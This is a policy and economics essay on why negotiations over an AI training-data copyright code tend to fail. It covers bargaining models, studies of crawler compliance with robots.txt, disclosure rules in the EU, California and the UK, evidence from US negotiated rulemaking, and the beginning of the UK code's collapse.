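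The option to train abroad limits what rightsholders in a stricter country can charge. Suppose a developer would pay 40 for licences if it had to train in Britain, but moving the work to a more permissive country would cost only 5. It would pay British rightsholders no more than 5. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that developers often train in the countries with the most flexible copyright laws. It also notes that litigants are challenging those permissive regimes, so moving abroad may be legally riskier than it looks. Some rightsholders want UK copyright law to cover models trained overseas, which would make moving much less useful to a company that wants British customers.

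In the same report, published in March, the UK government dropped its earlier preference for a broad copyright exception with an opt-out. It found no consensus on a replacement and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident the changes would work. British rightsholders avoided a change that would have weakened their position at home, but keeping UK law unchanged can't stop developers from training models abroad.

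Developers can also look for data that needs no licence. Most works in the public domain are old, so they are a poor substitute for recent journalism or technical writing. Synthetic data, which a model generates, can be new and plentiful, but Dai and colleagues cite research in which models deteriorated after repeated training on their own output. In their economic model, human work also gradually becomes more uniform and less useful for training as people use good models to help them write. These limits give developers a reason to keep paying for some human work, but not necessarily for any particular author's work.

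*Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) observes that wealthy companies can afford to combine licences with fair use litigation, and that a general duty to license could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars. Ross had far fewer options. It closed its platform in 2021, five years before it lost on appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

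### Scattered authors, collectives and holdouts

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how large media organisations have also pursued both licensing and litigation without waiting for the courts or Congress to resolve the issue. An author usually can't do either alone. Suppose the claim worth 100 belongs to 1,000 authors, each with a claim worth 0.1, and that a trial would cost 10 whether one author or all of them brought it. At even odds, an author acting alone would expect to win 0.05 and spend 10 to get it, so the developer can safely ignore her. Together, the authors would expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a trial, so they can credibly refuse any lower offer.

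An author selling alone is in a weak position even without legal costs. In Dai and colleagues' model, an AI company with buying power pays creators too little to support the amount of effort that would be best for society, even if creators have strong copyright and can license their work easily. The most original creators lose most relative to what they contribute, because the company prefers representative data. Individual authors also tend to need money sooner than the companies do, and Muthoo notes that poverty weakens a bargainer by making it harder to wait.

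Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all the creators and divide the payment according to what each contributes. In their model, this restores creators' share and their incentive to do original work. But they assume that the intermediary has full information and acts faithfully for its members. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* reports that many creators distrust existing licensing deals partly because they don't know where the money will go. A collective that can't tell them may have trouble recruiting the members it needs for bargaining power.

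Organising rightsholders into a few groups also creates the risk of holdouts, who refuse to sign in the hope of getting more than the others. Suppose a developer will pay up to 40 for ten catalogues, but only if it gets all ten, and each owner would accept 3. A deal is possible because the owners need only 30 in total. But if nine have already sold for 3 each, the tenth can ask for as much as 13, so every owner would prefer to sell last. If each of them demands 5, the total is 50 and the deal fails.

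Holding out works only if the developer can't do without the missing catalogue. For training alone, the developer can probably replace most individual works, so a lone holdout gets nothing, while a collective has power because it withholds the replacements too. To be safe from lawsuits, though, the developer has to settle with every owner who could sue. In the earlier example, where the claim is worth 100 and both sides expect even odds, the developer would pay up to 60 to settle with everyone. If the owners of 30 per cent of the claim stay out, it still expects to lose 15 to them and spend 10 on a trial, so it will pay the others no more than 35. The others would expect 35 from a joint trial, less 7 for their share of the costs, so they won't accept less than 28, and the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to 7.

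A collective that can bind its members avoids much of this problem by taking away their right to refuse, which some of them joined to protect.

### Refusal on principle

Some people reject a deal because they think it is wrong, whatever they could get elsewhere. Some illustrators, for example, want no AI training on their pictures at any price. If enough members of an affected group think this way, neither a clear ruling nor a higher offer will produce a code.

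Some apparent refusals on principle are also about money. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* records creators' fear that licensing deals will help build software that reduces the need for writers. A writer who expects a model to cost her 50 in future work should refuse a payment of 40, as an outside-option theorist would predict. But this reasoning doesn't explain the illustrator who would refuse at any price.

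Mnookin and Kornhauser thought that some parents would accept no sum of money for having less than a certain minimum of time with their child, but might trade time above that minimum for money. A code could similarly guarantee every artist the right to refuse and let those who agree negotiate the price. This would satisfy an illustrator who wants control over her own work, but not one who objects to anybody's work going into a model that might replace her.

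A declaration of principle can also be a bargaining tactic. Muthoo uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union officials who want $2 an hour persuade their members that anything much lower would be a failure. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without risking their jobs, so the employer may give in. If both sides commit themselves this way, neither can back down and the talks may collapse. The leader of an authors' group who has said that licensing is theft is in a similar position, even if she would privately accept a good licence.

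These replies can make the outside-option theory, like the threat theory, too easy to defend, because its supporters can attribute any refusal to a very high reservation point. A more informative test is whether a group's position changes when its alternatives do. If authors who rejected licensing on principle sign soon after a decisive defeat in court, they were probably counting on winning. If they still refuse when the code is clearly their best option, the objection is right about them. No American court ruling has yet been decisive enough against either side to allow that test.

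## The view that hidden information and unverifiable promises prevent agreement

The third explanation is that hidden information can stop the parties from agreeing even when a bargaining range exists. In the earlier examples, a publisher and a developer knew each other's limits, even if they disagreed about the law. In real talks over training data, neither side knows how far the other would go, and only the developer knows what happened to the works.

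### Why worthwhile deals fail

Suppose a publisher would accept as little as 30 for its archive and a developer would pay up to 50, but neither knows the other's limit. The publisher asks for 45 in case the developer can afford it. The developer offers 42 in case the publisher would take it. If both hold firm, they lose a deal worth 20 to them combined.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. In their model, a seller with one object faces one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and probabilities of the other's valuation. The two valuations are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both parties care only about their expected gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in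 money. Under these conditions, no procedure ensures that a trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The proof covers haggling, sealed bids and mediation because a mediator could reproduce the result of any procedure by asking both parties for their true valuations in confidence and then playing their strategies for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures in which honesty is each party's best strategy. To make it so, the mediator must leave each party enough profit that exaggerating gains it nothing, and these profits add up to more than the trade can provide.

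In the standard example, the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Both parties write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had found a pair of strategies for this game in which neither party can do better by changing its own. The seller asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4 and the buyer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. They trade only when

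(2/3)*v* + 1/12 ≥ (2/3)*c* + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces a larger expected gain, so even under the best procedure the parties miss every deal worth less than 1/4.

With full information they would trade half the time, whenever *v* is above *c*. On a square with *c* along one side and *v* along the other, those cases fill a triangle with an area of 1/2. Requiring a gap of 1/4 leaves a smaller triangle with sides of 3/4 and an area of (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, so the parties trade about 28 per cent of the time. The gap *d* between value and cost has a probability density of 1 − *d*. The expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*), which is 1/6 if they make every worthwhile trade and 9/64 if they make only those with a gap of at least 1/4. They capture 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gain, because the 44 per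 cent of worthwhile deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

A convener could restore the missing deals by paying the parties to take part, but the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as the trade is worth on average.

The result depends on the assumptions. If everyone knows that the developer values the archive at 40 or more and that the publisher would take 30 or less, a fixed price of 35 always works. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites research showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A market with many archives and developers could benefit from this, but a code is a single text that applies to everyone. It is more like a public good, for which Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a similar impossibility result by Laffont and Maskin.

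The theorem is better at explaining why marginal deals fail than why a whole industry can't agree. If a copyright code would really bring large gains to both sides, a loss of 16 per cent should not prevent it. But actual talks are less efficient than the best possible procedure, and the theorem puts no limit on how much worse they can be.

### What each side cannot see

A developer knows what it trained its model on and can run experiments to estimate how much a type of material helped. Rightsholders usually know neither. The British survey suggests this, since most artists in it were unsure whether developers had used their work.

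Developers don't know what rightsholders would accept. One clue is whether a site has opted out under the EU's text and data mining exception. Site owners usually do this in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected opt-out signals from 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and found opt-out rates from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic.

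Many of the site owners may never have chosen to opt out. Companies that host websites or online shops set 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones by default, but only 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries. The opt-out signal appeared on 60 to 95 per cent of a company's sites when the company set it by default, and on at most 2.1 per cent when customers had to switch it on.

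A developer that finds an opt-out therefore can't tell whether the owner objects to training, wants to be paid or has never seen the setting. Finding no opt-out is hardly more informative. The site's owner also may not own the copyright in what appears there. Many of the sites in the study are small shops, so the figures probably apply less to newspapers, which tend to manage their own files.

### Promises that nobody can check

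Even if each side knew the other's limit, a deal could fail because part of what a developer offers is a promise about its future conduct. Suppose it promises to leave an author's new books out of its training data, and keeping that promise would be worth 10 to her. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance it will keep its word, she will value the promise at 6. An honest developer gets no more credit than a dishonest one, because it can't prove it is honest.

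Penalties can make the promise more credible if someone is likely to catch a breach. If discovery is certain, a penalty of just over 3 will deter a developer that could gain 3 by using the books. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 30.

Researchers have had the most success checking promises about crawling, because a website's logs record who visits. Compliance depends heavily on the type of crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports what happened when researchers monitored their own websites for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, most of them collecting data for AI companies, and seven followed robots.txt. Bytespider read the file but ignored it. Of the 23 crawlers behind third-party AI assistants, 20 never fetched the file.

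Later studies have focused on page fetchers, which load a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment to follow robots.txt from the documentation for one of these fetchers, ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user starts the visit, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Anthropic still promises that all three of its crawlers will follow the file.

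*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested page fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on websites that the researchers controlled. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, and the researchers found no robots.txt request they could attribute to xAI's. A publisher would struggle to identify the xAI fetcher, because it presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in all. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the study measured whether fetchers checked robots.txt, not how often they entered forbidden pages.

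TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, found that about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers it identified in the first half of 2026 reached pages that European sites had closed to them, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives a TollBit figure of 30 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, but that is a share of all AI scraping, so the two figures don't show an improvement. TollBit benefits commercially if publishers think that robots.txt doesn't work. It also counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, even by operators that never promised to stay away, so OpenAI's fetcher scores badly although OpenAI isn't breaking its current promise.

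A developer could also keep its own crawler away and still get the material from someone else. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler a different set of invented details, such as a person's home town. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which crawler had supplied them. Some chatbots repeated details that the researchers had given only to a search engine's crawler. Once a search engine or AI company had indexed a site, blocking crawlers in robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of answers.

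The newest industry promise does not rule out training on material collected by others. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, for a single robots.txt entry that would refuse AI training by all participating companies. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to support the entry, OpenAI plans to within months, and Google plans to in 2027. Microsoft also backs it, while Meta has made no commitment. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the proposal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid material from outside scrapers or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

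Abu-Fadel also cites the finding that only 0.15 per cent of roughly a billion requests by the four companies' crawlers over 30 days were for robots.txt. This is less damning than it looks, because a crawler can read the file once and apply it to thousands of pages. The sample covered just over 50 publisher properties, so each received nearly 1,000 robots.txt requests a day on average, more than enough for the crawlers to keep up with any changes to the rules.

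It is also unclear what a promise to respect opt-outs covers. The European Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 on which technical signals developers should recognise, but Lawenda found that it had published no list by October 2026. A Hamburg appeal court said it was disputed whether a statement in ordinary language is enough to opt out. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. A developer and a publisher could therefore look at the same log and disagree about whether the developer had broken its promise.

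These studies all measure what crawlers fetch or what chatbots repeat. They cannot establish that a developer left a particular work out of its training data, because only the developer has those records.

### Why disclosure is both a remedy and a threat

Requiring developers to disclose what they used would let a rightsholder judge a deal, but the same information would help it win a lawsuit.

Suppose the law is clear and a court would award a publisher 100 if a developer had copied its archive. A trial costs each side 10, and the publisher thinks there is an even chance that the developer copied it. The publisher expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from suing, so it will settle for 40. A developer that copied the archive expects to lose 110 at trial and would gladly pay 40, but one that didn't would rather spend 10 defending itself. If a developer refuses to pay, the publisher can't tell whether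 it is innocent or bluffing.

Disclosure would settle the matter. The publisher would drop its claim against the innocent developer and refuse anything below 90 from the one that copied. The second developer therefore has 50 or more to lose from opening its records. (This also takes the example outside Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, since what the developer knows affects the publisher's own reservation point.)

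Developers have reasons not to disclose their training data. A frontier model needs billions of items for training, so few developers can be confident that they owe nothing to anyone. A detailed list could also show competitors how to assemble similar data. Without these reasons, an innocent developer should want to disclose, and silence should look like an admission.

When the law is unclear, disclosure can prevent a settlement. Suppose the publisher thinks it would have a 65 per cent chance of winning if it could prove copying, and the developer thinks the chance is 35 per cent. While the publisher thinks copying is only 50 per cent likely, it will accept as little as 0.5 × 65 − 10 = 22.5. A developer that copied the archive will pay up to 35 + 10 = 45, so they can settle. Once the publisher knows about the copying, it will want at least 65 − 10 = 55, which is more than the developer will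 pay. Greater openness should therefore produce more agreements where the courts have clarified the law, but it may produce more trials where they haven't.

In Britain, each side has argued for the kind of disclosure that suits it. The UK government found that the creative industries strongly supported mandatory standards, which they saw as key to enforcing their rights. Technology companies also supported transparency but wanted high-level, industry-led commitments. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's analysis of the government's report, notes that over 90 per cent of respondents to the official consultation agreed that developers should disclose what they used. Most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, so this figure mainly shows how united they were.

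### Disclosure rules in the EU, California and the UK

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including providers that haven't signed the EU's code, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The official template asks for the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. It does not require a list of individual works, so a newspaper might find its domain in a summary, but a novelist could not look up a book. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office can now enforce it, although the UK government noted in March that the EU's transparency rules were already under review.

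Wiggin observes that California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act contains similar obligations. The Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data includes copyright material. Most authors already assume that a large model's training data includes such material, so they learn nothing new when a summary confirms it. To find out whether a particular book was used, an author would probably have to sue and ask the court to order the developer to produce its records.

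The UK has no such duty, although it came close to adopting one. During the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose the copyright works they used, as rightsholders had asked, and the Commons rejected the proposal each time. The final Act instead required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic impact assessment.

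The report, published in March 2026, proposed working with industry on best practice, which might inform later legislation. Phelan then petitioned Parliament, in *Protect creators' rights*, for a statutory duty detailed enough for creators to identify use of their work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. The petition had passed 10,000 signatures when the government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

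The EU and California have made developers reveal more about their sources, but not enough to give most authors the evidence they would need for a claim. That limit may have made the rules politically possible. It also makes the rules less useful in negotiations, because an author still can't tell whether a developer used her work or how much it contributed.

### Deals made in secrecy

Hidden information does not always prevent agreement, since many publishers have licensed their work to developers that keep their training data secret. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024, and the UK government found in 2026 that the licensing market was still growing, although few terms were public.

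A publisher can avoid much of the problem by licensing future access to its archive for a fixed fee. It can check that the money has arrived. It needs to know what supplying the archive would cost it, but not which articles the developer will use or how much they will improve a model. It may charge too little as a result, but the deal can still leave it better off.

Payment by use is harder. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store pages fetched for one user and reuse them to answer others, in some cases for a day or more. A publisher that charges one cent per fetch would earn only one cent from a stored page that helped to answer 500 questions, and the publisher's logs would show only the first visit.

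Benefits that the contract doesn't guarantee are riskier still. Publishers often hope that a licence will bring them readers as well as money. According to TollBit data reported by Digiday, the click-through rate from AI tools to sites with licensing deals fell from 8.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33 per cent in the fourth. The overall rate in TollBit's data also fell, from 0.8 per cent in the second quarter to 0.27 per cent in the fourth, so the licensed sites still did better than average. But a publisher that had accepted a lower fee in the hope of more traffic would have been disappointed, even though the developer had broken no promise.

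These deals are consistent with the theorem, which predicts that the most valuable trades will survive. Large publishers with archives that developers badly want should be able to reach agreement despite the secrecy, while smaller owners miss out. The outside-option theory makes the same prediction, because large publishers can also afford to sue. The pattern of licensing therefore can't show which explanation is right.

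Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle to a code than to a licence. A publisher with a licence can take a fixed payment and not worry about how the developer uses its archive. Most authors covered by a code would receive only promises about what developers will collect, disclose or leave alone, and they have no way to check most of those promises.

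## The view that the design of the talks decides, and the view that agreement is the wrong aim

The fourth explanation is that a code's success depends largely on who takes part in the talks, what they discuss and when the talks end. The convener chooses all three, but can't change how a court will rule or what a developer has already copied. A rival school argues that even well-run talks can harm an affected group, because they make companies look responsible and give legislators a reason to wait.

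Much of the evidence on design comes from American regulation. In negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a proposed rule. Agreement must be unanimous unless all the members accept a lower threshold. The agency usually adopts the committee's text as its proposal and then invites public comment, as with any other rule. The final rule is binding, unlike a voluntary code, but the bargaining is similar.

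### The conditions for successful talks

The lawyer Philip Harter, an early advocate of the method, drew up a list of favourable conditions in *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), based on earlier cases in which opponents had negotiated over public policy. Above all, no party should be able to get what it wants alone. The ability to cause delay can give a weaker group enough power. Environmentalists in Colorado, for example, could hold up a uranium mine by challenging its environmental impact statement, so the company negotiated with them even though it was confident of winning.

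Harter put the practical limit at about 15 negotiators, roughly the number who can sit around a table, though each could speak for a larger group. The issues should be ready for negotiation, which they aren't while the parties are still filing lawsuits or running media campaigns to show their strength. A decision should be inevitable, and preferably imminent, so that someone else will make it if the talks fail. The participants should expect the agency to use what they agree on.

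Finally, the parties should have several issues to trade, and none should depend on fundamental values. Trading helped settle a dispute over a power station near the Grand Canyon, described in *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a 70 per cent cut in sulphur emissions, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the station's owners agreed on 90 per cent, averaged over a year. In exchange for the higher percentage, the owners got much more freedom over when to make the cuts.

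Harter didn't think every condition had to hold. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) restates his list as six conditions, one of which is that the parties must be "known or knowable". A newspaper publisher meets that condition, but the people who will appear in deepfakes next year don't, because nobody can identify them yet.

 

Several of these conditions are beyond a convener's control. A convener can limit the number of negotiators, choose the agenda and promise to use the result. But the balance of power depends mostly on the parties' outside options, and a decision is inevitable only if a court or government will make one. Harter's list therefore supports the earlier explanations as much as it supports this one.

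The same is true of *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, Ansell and Gash's much larger review of 137 cases in which public agencies brought outside groups into formal talks aimed at consensus. It found that bitter opponents could work together if they needed each other, while groups that trusted each other could fail because each found it easier to act alone. In Nevada, talks over a desert tortoise succeeded after a court refused to overturn the animal's emergency listing as endangered, because opponents of the listing could no longer hope to win in court.

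Ansell and Gash still thought design mattered. They found broad support for open access, clear ground rules and a leader the parties trust. After a history of hostility, they advised, a convener should set aside time to build trust, and shouldn't start the talks if it can't justify spending that time. Early agreement on small points can help. Researchers disagreed about deadlines, which prevent endless meetings but may cut off useful discussion. A consensus rule protects minority views but can produce a stalemate or a text so weak that nobody objects to it.

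The review can't show how much each feature contributes. Ansell and Gash had planned a statistical analysis, but the studies used inconsistent terms and left out too much information, so they built a model from some of the cases and revised it against further batches. Very few of the studies measured policy results, so the review couldn't establish whether collaboration works better than adversarial policymaking. It also covered only talks in which outside groups shared in the decisions, which probably excludes the EU's expert-drafted code for general-purpose AI.

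### Testing negotiated rulemaking

Supporters claimed that negotiated rulemaking saved time and prevented lawsuits. The National Performance Review, a Clinton administration programme, reported that opponents challenged 80 per cent of EPA rules in court but only 20 per cent of negotiated ones.

Coglianese tested both claims. He identified 67 negotiated rulemakings that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had abandoned 13 of them, 19 were still pending and 35 had produced a final rule. Those 35 took an average of 835 days, and a median of 651, from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. To compare negotiated with ordinary rulemaking, he concentrated on the EPA, which had completed the most negotiated rules.

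| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to completion | 1,013 days (12 rules) | 1,108 days (150 substantial rules begun in 1986–89) |
| Share challenged in court | 50 per cent (6 of 12) | 26 per cent of all rules, 1987–91; 35 per cent of significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–91 |

The apparent saving of three months is doubtful because the two averages use different starting points. Coglianese counted from the EPA's announcement that it would negotiate, while the comparison study counted from a rule's entry into the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that both methods covered, his later start made the process look 131 days shorter. His average also left out three unfinished negotiated rules. If the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days. The median for the 12 finished rules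 was more favourable, at 777 days against 872, but adding the other three would have raised it to 1,104.

The 80 per cent litigation rate was not based on any analysis. Coglianese traced it to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA. Negotiated rules looked successful partly because their supporters had compared them with this rate, which was about three times too high.

Twelve rules make a small sample. If opponents challenged negotiated rules 35 per cent of the time, chance alone would produce six or more challenges among 12 rules about one time in five. The figures therefore don't establish that negotiation causes lawsuits. They are better evidence against the claim that it prevents them. If negotiation had halved the risk to 17.5 per cent, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in a hundred. (Both calculations treat the challenges as independent and the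 rules as otherwise comparable.)

Some of those who sued had taken part in the talks. One report described an agreement on cleaner petrol as nearly litigation-proof, but the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, sued within ten days of the final rule. It objected to the EPA's plan to publish information about individual refiners. It later argued that limits on nitrogen oxides contradicted the negotiated agreement, which the EPA denied. Coglianese concluded that formal negotiation can create new conflicts because the parties may later dispute what they agreed.

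### What Harter and Coglianese still dispute

Harter called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He objected that official notices made negotiation look slow, because some agencies had published a proposed rule before deciding to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had counted only from the announcement of the talks. Harter also pointed out that one EPA rule, on chemical leaks, was late because Congress had amended the Clean Air Act. Coglianese agreed but said that new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

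Outsiders had sued over terms that the participants accepted, so Harter was wrong when he told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact. But a weaker version of his point holds up, which is that a lawsuit doesn't always mean the negotiation failed. It can be a precaution, or a response to what an agency did after the talks. A water suppliers' association that had taken part in one set of talks sued over a testing procedure that, it said, had not been in the proposed rule. It had only 45 days to sue, and it withdrew the case after further discussions with the EPA. Courts decided only two of the six challenges.

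Scholars also disagree about what negotiation is for. Harter later argued that it produces better rules. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence for this. Freeman and Langbein, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, put more weight on whether participants regard the process as legitimate, but acknowledged that most claims on both sides remained largely untested. In interviews that Coglianese cites, 85 per cent of participants in negotiated rules said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, compared with 76 per cent for conventional rules. The two groups did not differ significantly in the value they placed on taking part. Environmental groups were less satisfied with formal negotiation than other participants.

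### The case against seeking agreement

The strongest case against such talks is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The report examined 40 international initiatives in which companies, campaigners and sometimes governments set standards for business, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's standards for timber. It concluded that these initiatives had entrenched corporate power. The people whose rights were at stake seldom helped to govern the initiatives, many of the standards overlooked the root causes of abuse, monitoring was inadequate, and victims had little prospect of a remedy.

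MSI Integrity found little evidence that the initiatives protected the people they were meant to protect. It accepted that they could help with dialogue and building trust, but argued that they were no substitute for public regulation. Its evidence is stronger on how the initiatives work than on what they achieve. Researchers can learn who governs an initiative from its rules, but it is much harder to know how the industry would have behaved without it, or whether a law would have come sooner.

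Critics worry about delay because companies can cite respected campaigners' participation as proof that they are dealing with a problem. A weak code is more likely to forestall a law, as in the earlier example, if the affected group helped write it.

Research gives some support to the suspicion that AI companies consult people mainly for their own purposes. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The documents recommended involving outsiders for reasons that included redistributing power, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. But the survey and interviews showed that companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as improving a product for customers or complying with rules, and that commercial pressures discouraged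 them from going further.

The survey was about developing particular AI systems, not negotiating a code, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from an online platform that recruits research participants. A company that consults people only to improve its product might still make real concessions to a union that can stop work.

Agreement can also hurt people who took no part in the talks. *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advised agencies on procedure, told conveners to consider the risk that a consensus would raise prices or keep competitors out. For example, large AI developers and publishers might agree on licensing terms that only large developers could afford.

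### Whether procedure can correct unequal resources

Defenders of negotiation accept that the parties are unequal but think a good convener can compensate. The National Coal Policy Project, which brought industry and environmentalists together in the 1970s, paid the environmentalists' expenses from foundation and government money so that they wouldn't depend on corporate funds. Freeman and Langbein found that negotiated rulemaking placed disproportionate costs on smaller groups, which had more trouble deciding whether to join, but richer parties didn't seem to gain undue influence as a result.

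That is probably the best evidence that procedure can help, but it comes from committees where each member could block a consensus and a public agency would make the final rule. An affected group in talks over an AI code may have neither protection.

Ansell and Gash concluded that when important groups can't take part meaningfully, effective collaboration requires a deliberate effort to strengthen them. Otherwise, stronger parties can manipulate the process. They cite talks in Ontario on job training and workplace safety that failed because companies could reach senior officials through informal channels. Campaigners made a similar complaint about model providers' access to the drafting of the EU code. Equal speaking time does little to offset private access to officials. A convener that openly helps the weaker side may also lose its reputation for neutrality.

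Harter was closer to the critics here than his reputation as an advocate suggests. He thought negotiation inappropriate if one party could dictate the outcome, because the others would need the safeguards of ordinary rulemaking. The two schools disagree about less extreme cases. The design school expects funding, expert help and a right to block agreement to balance power enough for a fair deal. Its critics think power comes from laws, strikes and lawsuits, which no procedure can supply.

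The critics have the better argument about bargaining power. Funding can pay for an expert to explain how a model uses training data, and it can compensate a freelance illustrator for the weeks of work she misses. But it can't give her anything that a developer would lose if she left the talks. A right to block the text would give her that leverage, but only if the companies want an agreement badly enough to accept such a rule.

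### Whether to stay or leave

Defenders of participation reply that a group that stays away gets a weaker text. The talks over an EPA rule on wood furniture coatings support them. Environmental groups worried that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, and they secured a list of substances "of potential concern". Three chemical industry associations had no seat on the committee and had to challenge the list in court.

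Outsiders can still do well if they have a good legal claim. The National Tank Truck Carriers, a trade association with no representative in the petrol talks, sued over a provision that made its members liable for substandard fuel, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule. But an affected group usually can't go to court to strengthen a weak promise in a voluntary code, so it may have more to lose by staying out than a trade association does in federal rulemaking.

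Leaving makes more sense for a group that expects to do better elsewhere. Some environmental groups that had campaigned for strip-mining legislation refused to join the National Coal Policy Project because they thought any agreement could only compromise the new law. Those that joined reached agreement with industry on more than 200 recommendations, most of which never became law. The groups that refused gave up little, since Congress had already passed the legislation they wanted.

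Whether a group should stay in the talks depends on how much it can improve the code by staying and how much it can raise the chance of a law by leaving. Suppose, as before, that a law would be worth 14 to the group. If the group stays, it gets a code worth 5 and a 25 per cent chance of a law, for an expected value of 5 + 0.25 × 14 = 8.5. If it leaves, the companies adopt a code worth only 2. Leaving is better only if it raises the chance of a law by more than 3/14, or about 21 percentage points. If staff time and expert advice take 1 off the value of staying, the threshold falls to 2/14, or about 14 points.

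Critics of participation think that a group's public walkout can greatly influence legislators. Defenders of participation doubt that legislators pay that much attention. If no law is expected, the defenders are probably right that the group should stay, provided that the improvements it can make to the text outweigh the drawbacks of taking part.

A threat to leave may also win concessions, but only if the others need the group. When one party left the EPA's talks on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, it prevented a full consensus, but the agency still issued a rule. The process took nearly seven years, and both farmers and workers criticised the result. With a voluntary code, a group that leaves can at least stop the companies from using its name, as the digital rights organisation Access Now did when it resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020.

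A group can also stay without endorsing everything. Participants in the coal project set aside questions where their values were too far apart, and published each side's position and its reasons for disagreeing. Similarly, an authors' organisation could accept a code's disclosure rules while recording its objection to unlicensed training. Companies might still advertise the organisation's participation more prominently than its dissent.

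## Why the UK copyright code collapsed

The UK government turned to a negotiated code after its first plan, to change the law, failed. British copyright law allows text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial purposes, and only by people with lawful access to the works. In June 2022, the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) announced a new exception that would allow mining for any purpose. Rightsholders could not have opted out or forbidden mining in their contracts, according to *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

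Publishers and music companies objected to the planned exception. The head of the Publishers Association called it "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" (Out-Law's legal news article *UK AI copyright code expected this autumn*, August 2023). On 1 February 2023, the science minister George Freeman confirmed in the House of Commons that the government was dropping the exception (Slaughter and May's *Another change of tack*).

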